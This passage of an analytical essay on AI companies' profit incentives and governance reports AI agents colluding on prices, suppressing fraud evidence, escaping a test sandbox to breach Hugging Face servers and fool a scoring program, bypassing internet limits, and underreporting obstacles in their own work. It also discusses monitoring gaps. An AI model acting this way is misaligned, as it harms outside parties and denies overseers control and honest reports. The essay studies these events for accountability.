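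In other experiments, the pursuit of profit by AI models harms people more directly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on AI agents that set prices in a simulated market. Independent competitors would charge 1.47 in the simulation's units, and a monopoly would charge 1.93. Agents told simply to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average, which earned them 44% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price to 1.90 and reduced profits, leaving both customers and companies worse off. The experiment compares the agents' prices with a theoretical price rather than with those of agents pursuing another goal, so it does not show whether the profit instruction caused the higher prices.

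*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 AI models that were told to maximise a company's profitability. Most of them suppressed evidence of fraud and violence, though the scenario was far more dramatic than most real situations are likely to be.

### Models trained to win customers

A model can learn to mislead people even if nobody gives it a profit goal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers simulated by another AI model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. In some versions, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with election messages and simulated voters, and with social media posts and simulated users.

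When the researchers showed real people pairs of pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's 56% of the time. But harmful content became more common after training in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The training rewarded models for persuading customers, not for lying, but false claims were sometimes persuasive.

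The relative increases that El and Zou emphasise sound worse than the underlying rates. In the most striking case, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. On social media, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though its posts became more popular, so winning an audience does not always require more falsehood. Both models are far weaker than those that frontier companies now sell. Another AI model judged which messages were harmful, although people checked its accuracy.

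Even a small increase could matter for a company that sends millions of messages. The experiment also suggests how a company could mislead its customers even if none of its managers are dishonest. If it keeps whichever messages sell best and nobody checks whether they are true, it will sometimes keep false ones.

Training models to compete for votes had a similar effect to training them to compete for sales. Disinformation in the election messages rose from 5.7% to as much as 7.2% for Qwen, and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. Politicians who trained models this way would face the same problem, even though they have no shareholders.

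## Company structures meant to hold profit in check: OpenAI and Anthropic

In J. Scott Armstrong's role-play, boards were most likely to recall the dangerous drug when some of their members represented customers and employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a stronger check, letting people who are charged with protecting the mission and whom investors do not choose appoint most or all of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) did not seem enough because the law doesn't make a PBC's directors answer to the public or give them an incentive to act in its interest.

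### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and relied on donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors and pay staff partly in equity. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation.

OpenAI's investors accepted a limit on their profits, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts at up to 100 times their investment. At that limit, a $10 million investment could earn at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity instead of investors. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

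A cap like this changes incentives only near the limit. An investor who has already made 100 times his money gains nothing if the company takes another risk to earn more. Until then, he has the same reasons as any other shareholder to favour an early launch. The cap might have mattered most if OpenAI had become extraordinarily powerful, but the company abolished it in 2025 before it could have much effect.

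### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier that year, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and most of them threatened to accept. Many had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

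People still disagree about the directors' motives. One director said afterwards that they had aimed to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it. However, Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

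These explanations are partly compatible, because a board learns about dangerous models mostly from the chief executive and cannot oversee safety if it doesn't believe him. But the review is a good reason not to treat the episode as a simple contest between safety and profit, since nobody has identified a particular model or release that the directors were trying to stop.

The outcome of Altman's dismissal is clearer than its cause. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Investors still had influence without votes, and denying them votes had no effect on employees who owned equity and could find work elsewhere.

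### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. She legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted the company to keep the nonprofit in charge. They let the conversion go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments from OpenAI.

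Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) and can also remove them. It keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or let other shareholders vote on directors.

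The PBC's charter must require that, on questions of safety and security, directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the earlier example, they would have to ignore the $20 billion from an early launch.

Directors can get round the rule in two ways. If they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build AGI first, they can argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for staying ahead. In the race models, a team with that belief takes fewer precautions than one that only wants money. Directors can also decide that a question is not about safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security". Directors could, for example, treat how much computing power to use for monitoring as a safety question or as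 a budget question, and shareholders' interests count only in the second case.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee must approve what the PBC does on safety and security. It can order precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own rules would allow. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

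Most promises that companies make about their mission have no outside enforcer, but California's attorney general can enforce these. He can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and the foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The notice requirement doesn't let him veto the change, but it gives him time to sue. A future attorney general could also agree to weaker terms, and Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI might ask for them if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation.

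### How OpenAI's safety committee has used its power

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work came out in Musk's lawsuit over a different matter. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity" by turning it into a business. He asked for more than $100 billion in damages, payable to the nonprofit, and for the removal of both men. After a trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed his claims in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

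Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had objected.

This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers submit. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or at what cost. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee's judgement, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

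Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more with its present resources. Its members are part-time directors, and although the foundation has hired people to manage its grants, there is no public sign that anyone works full-time on overseeing the PBC. When the group published its criticism in September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who were recently appointed to both boards, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

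One of the group's complaints is now out of date. The attorneys general had given the foundation until October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only on its board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up that role in September. He can observe the PBC's board but not vote on it. Having two such directors helps, but the others still have to serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

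The foundation also has money at stake. Its shares are worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion it could otherwise give away. Even a director who cares only about good causes therefore has a reason to want a high share price. The mission-only rule is supposed to keep that out of safety decisions, but nobody can check what directors are thinking when they vote.

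The committee's power to halt releases also could not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during internal testing, which comes before release. The committee's remit includes how OpenAI develops models, but it could hardly have intervened without knowing about earlier escapes. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anybody told the committee about them.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

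Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold profit in check. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now elect one another for one-year terms. When the company listed in November 2026, it used five classes of shares to divide control between the trust and the seven co-founders, as Lichtenberg and Financial Express describe.

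| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
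| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% does not shrink if Anthropic issues more shares or if they sell or give away most of their own. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake. They decide by majority, so any four can control the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days.

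The trust's share has no expiry date, but its power is indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, which seems to overstate its power. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves; they can only choose directors who might dismiss him.

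Even that depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. With one seat empty, the trust's directors had no majority, and under the charter then in force Amodei, as chief executive, would break a tie.

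The guardians' expertise matters too. Armstrong's boards behaved better only when they also saw figures for the harm their product did, and somebody has to know which figures to ask for. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. thezvi thinks the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety committee was the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL. Such people may be very good at recognising evasive answers. But they probably depend more on company researchers to identify technical dangers than OpenAI's committee does, because Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers themselves.

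Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect the result of any shareholder vote. It also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic said that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

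These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to sacrifice anything. Investors valued the company at about $2 trillion despite them, which suggests they expect it will rarely give up much money on principle.

### Whether shareholders can still overrule Anthropic's trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called this a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

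A form of this power appears to have survived the listing but passed to different people. Before the listing, loops found no provision in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the provision must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. On this reading, outside investors can no longer override the trust on their own.

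A made-up threshold illustrates the difference. If overruling the trust took 75% of the general vote, public shareholders could not do it even if they all agreed, because they have at most 49.9%. The founders would start with 50.1% and need only about half of the remaining votes. (The actual rule may count employees' votes separately.)

The change protects the trust from a fund manager who wants higher profits next quarter, but not from the people inside the company, whose fortunes depend on the share price. The founders have pledged most of their money to charity, which weakens any selfish motive, but like OpenAI's foundation, they may want the shares to be valuable to fund the causes they support.

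### Guardians who do too little

In Hart and Zingales's model, "amoral drift" occurs when a bidder buys a careful company to make it careless. Such a bidder could not take over Anthropic or OpenAI without the cooperation of the guardians or founders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies will drift anyway, mainly because of "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also own a share of the company's future profits. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, so employees can get their way by threatening to leave, and suppliers by threatening to withhold supplies.

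In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft reversed a decision they had no formal power to reverse, which fits this argument well. The company's attempt a year later to escape the nonprofit's control also fits, since it was seeking capital on more ordinary terms. The attorneys general blocked that move, so the guardians did not have to. Anthropic's structure seems to have made superstakeholders more important, if employees and founders together are now the only people who can overrule the trust.

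According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and its large shareholders can sue trustees who break the trust's rules. But shareholders have no reason to sue trustees who allow a dangerous and profitable launch, so the threat of a lawsuit pushes trustees only towards profit. OpenAI's structure is better in this respect, because an attorney general can act for the public.

Yet the prediction is hard to refute. If guardians never block anything, their defenders can say that managers anticipate their objections, and if they do block something, critics can say that blocking it cost the company little. Kolter's two delays contradict the strongest version of the prediction, that guardians have no influence at all, but they are consistent with guardians acting only when little money is at stake.

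### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that the guardians may do something drastic that harms both investors and the mission, which they call "double trouble". They see this risk because the guardians answer to nobody and no company can pay them according to how well they achieve the mission, since "benefiting humanity" cannot be measured the way profit can. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, is the only company they know of that tried such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

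Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered those sales inconsistent with the mission.

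Customers boycotted Unilever's products in response, several American states sold its securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever also made an unpopular bid for a consumer-health business in early 2022, so the ice-cream dispute probably does not explain the entire fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had helped cause the opposite of what they wanted. Three years later Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands.

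Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company by dismissing Altman, and they lost their seats. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with it. The dismissal is less clearly connected to those departures than the boycott is to the permanent licence, because the researchers might have left anyway.

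Other companies have combined a mission with profit without such trouble. A trust that funds a school for poor children controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation that pays for scientific research controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have outside investors, but the school and the research get more money when the company earns more, so the guardians and investors usually want the same thing. Bosch and Patagonia have owners with a mission and no outside investors. OpenAI's foundation resembles Hershey's trust when it makes grants, since it has more to give when the company earns more. But when it considers halting a model, its mission may conflict with profit, as it did for Ben & Jerry's directors, and this makes its two roles hard to combine.

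Fried and Reiter accept that investors' losses alone do not count against guardians. Guardians fail only if the mission also suffers. If they gave up profit to spare everyone else a much larger expected harm, they would be doing their job.

It is less obvious that either board had too much power. Unilever could undo the Ben & Jerry's decision because it still controlled operations, and OpenAI's staff could undo the dismissal because the company would have been worth little without them. Both boards took a drastic step against people whose cooperation they needed, so the two cases could also be used to argue that guardians are too weak. Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" that lets investors remove the guardians, though they concede that it makes guardians less able to protect the public. If weakness was the problem, it would be better to give guardians their own staff, early information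 and limited powers they can use often, such as delaying a release.

Two cases are too few to decide between these views. If each arrangement of this kind had a 22% chance of breaking down, both would still break down about 5% of the time, so the record rules out only failure rates below about 22%. The record looks better when measured in years. Ben & Jerry's directors worked alongside Unilever for 25 years, and OpenAI has had both guardians and investors for seven, which makes two breakdowns in 32 years. Anthropic's arrangement has not yet faced a public conflict between its trust and its founders, and nobody knows who would win one.

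### Companies without guardians

Fried and Reiter point out that guardians at one or two companies may also achieve little if other companies rush to take the business those companies turn down. Google, Meta and xAI have founders with extra votes but no body comparable to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

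A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse a profitable launch or order a dangerous one, and directors who object risk losing their seats. At Anthropic, four founders have to agree before they can use their special vote, and they cannot use it to replace the trust's directors. Founder control also shuts out shareholders who want more caution. Activist shareholders at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them until it settled with the states in August 2026.

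## What AI companies did when safety had a price

Anthropic's trustees and founders have never had to settle a public dispute over an expensive safety decision, but managers at AI companies have made several such decisions. Enough is public to compare what each company knew, what caution would have cost, what the company chose and who revealed the choice.

### How OpenAI missed the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct access to the internet, but agents running on the models got out. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code between 10 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and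 collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had shared an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Six weeks later, the leaders who handled incidents still did not know about the board |
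| 27 June | An alarm led responders to ExploitGym agents that were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
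| 19–20 July | Another alarm led to files containing Hugging Face's stolen passwords | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Stopping the test on 27 June would have delayed measuring a model that no customer was waiting for. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone weighed that delay against the danger to other companies. DuPont's executives discussed the C8 in their neighbours' water and decided to keep using the chemical, whereas OpenAI's staff seem not to have understood what they were seeing. The incident is therefore weak evidence of greed and much stronger evidence that the company could not recognise a danger and report it to someone with the authority to act.

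Cost probably mattered more in OpenAI's earlier decision about what to monitor. The company already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning and raised an alarm. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later extended such monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, it described the computing cost as significant.

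The failure was also expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.002% of the company's valuation in March, so the two-week halt in training probably hurt the company more. In hindsight, monitoring the test would have been worth the money, but a manager deciding in advance would have had to pay to monitor every test, including those in which nothing went wrong.

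### What the public learned, and from whom

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced it and one day after making the connection. That was much faster than Exxon or DuPont. But silence would have been risky, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. But OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and it found out partly by comparing findings with Hugging Face. The statement did not mention the warnings in May and June. Fortune (2026) reported that when other AI executives demanded details that week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists'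 questions and said the company was still investigating.

On 26 August OpenAI published the full timeline, including the advice not to stop the test. It admitted that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. Companies rarely volunteer evidence this damaging, and most of the case against OpenAI's handling of the incident comes from its own report.

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. They corrected the company's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said it was to steal the test's solutions, but the researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program.

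METR's report describes the investigation's limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also says it worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some decisions about wording. Most importantly, the agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the only account of why staff let the test continue comes from OpenAI.

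### Three dismissals

METR also figured in a dispute that October. On the 9th, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was part of his job.

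Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives outsiders access to secret models needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and a researcher could break those rules for good reasons. The public evidence does not show whether these three did, or whether OpenAI would have treated someone less critical the same way for a similar breach.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An outside investigator with six days to understand a complicated incident relies on employees to point out what matters. Employees who fear for their jobs, and for shares that may be worth millions, will say less.

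### Two rulebooks

OpenAI's main safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the newer one "watered-down".

Under the older framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability in hacking, AI research, or biology and chemistry. It must also work with outside testers and apply its rules to models that only its staff use. According to the group, the newer framework leaves out the duty to stop, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and mainly covers models released to customers. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so on this reading the newer rules would mostly not have applied to it.

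The difference matters because California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it publishes under the law. OpenAI's weaker promises are therefore the ones it can be fined for breaking. This gives companies a reason to promise little in these frameworks. Critics have already accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, an accusation the company disputes.

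Not For Private Gain, which campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, gives the company little credit in its comparison for keeping the older framework in force. In August OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have critical hacking ability and paused some work on them until it had stronger security. The older framework did not specify which safeguards such a model needed, even though OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when models were already approaching or reaching the thresholds.

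On 26 August the company said that its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted the run two days later. It may have had the evidence it wanted by then, but outsiders could not check.

### The September pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI's own monitoring caught the next escape. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. No outsider seems to have been harmed. Yet OpenAI permanently stopped training that model, and on 25 September it paused all training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. In a report quoted by Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company explained that its argument for the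 model's safety had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company discovered the problem itself, the incident was minor, and the pause delayed work on its most capable models.

But its response was slower than it had promised. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and somebody did so by hand about two and a half hours after a human had acknowledged the alert. (OpenAI may not have classed this alert as one of the most severe.)

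OpenAI was also under pressure from outside. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites that summer. On the Education Department's site, the agents found developers' access keys, though they gathered only public data. Separately, the evaluation company Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a website of the same department. OpenAI has not confirmed this. A company in that position gains some goodwill from a pause, so it is hard to say how much conscience motivated the decision.

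Three days later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of its annual conference for developers. The same day, the British government's AI Security Institute published its tests of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. AFP reports that in these tests GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra had triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different things, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's would have thought the newer model safer.

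OpenAI did not abandon the whole generation. In October it published safety tests for a separate model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a routine check, based on the company's July failure, of whether the model leaves a deliberately exposed target alone when it is stuck on an ExploitGym problem.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised better results than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, so the cancellation had evidently not deterred investors.

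OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported poorly on its own work, and GPT-6.2 still had that problem. According to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on a task. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to know whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether the company had lowered it.

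### A Chinese company gives up some ability

Moonshot, a Chinese company, accepted a drop in its model's performance to make it safer. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

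Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and did so on 4 November. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't add restrictions to their copies or switch them off, as it could if it only rented the model out, and users can often train away the model's refusals. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one of the few precautions that may still work after release. No scandal involving Kimi seems to have forced Moonshot to act, and developers advertise with test scores.

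The sacrifice was modest, though. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Few paying customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index among models that anyone can download.

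### Anthropic

By August, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, but they did not have to break out because somebody had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain attributes that error to an outside contractor and considers OpenAI's incident more serious.

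Anthropic published its account on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. It then paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks, longer than OpenAI's first pause, but revealed this only around the beginning of September, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A secret pause brings no publicity while it lasts, which makes it somewhat better evidence of sincerity than an announced one. But Anthropic's rivals could not slow down in response to a pause they did not know about.

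Anthropic has weakened its written safety promises. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, and committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer had to protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the general commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors moved ahead would not help anybody.

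Kaplan's argument is the one that the race models predict, and it may be correct. A company that admits it will not stop alone is also more honest than one that maintains a promise it doesn't expect to honour. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. But the old policy was valuable because it would have applied when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition became fiercer. Within six months, that summer, it paused some training anyway, which was more than its new promises required, but nobody could have relied on it to do so in advance.

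OpenAI's framework has had a similar escape clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's main lapse was in disclosure. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it and other companies had promised to be open about how they test their most capable models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a safety report, and the first version of the report was thin. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise, and it replied that it was meeting its commitments. The tests themselves may have been adequate. Publishing the report on time would have taken Google almost no effort or, if the report was not ready, a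 three-week delay to the model. In February 2025, Google also dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, citing global competition among its reasons.

xAI was later still. It had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and published one in August. Grok 4 had gone on sale in July, six weeks before its safety report appeared.

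xAI's most serious known failure began around the turn of 2026, when users of the social network X had Grok produce sexualised images of real women and of children. The images were public, so xAI must have known about them almost at once. It first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced the abuse but also gave people a reason to subscribe. It blocked sexualised edits of real people about a week later, after several governments had begun investigations or blocked Grok. xAI would have lost little except some popularity by blocking the images effectively.

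In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Staff from Meta's legal and public policy teams had approved the guidelines. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In 2026 one of Meta's models also hacked another company during testing. The press reported it that August, two weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure.

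None of these cases is comparable to the Hugging Face attack in technical difficulty. But in most of them, the company was late to take a precaution that required few resources.

### Scores for kept promises

Episodes like these get noticed because something went wrong, so they are a poor basis for ranking companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It scores 16 companies on their public disclosures, using detailed criteria for each of the eight promises that companies made to the American government from 2023 onwards.

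The 16 companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. They did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its models well but says nothing publicly about it would also score zero, and a prudent security team might prefer that silence. The scores therefore measure how much companies tell the public about keeping their promises, which is related to keeping them but easier.

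OpenAI's later record illustrates the problem. The company with the best score had the worst known incident about a year later.

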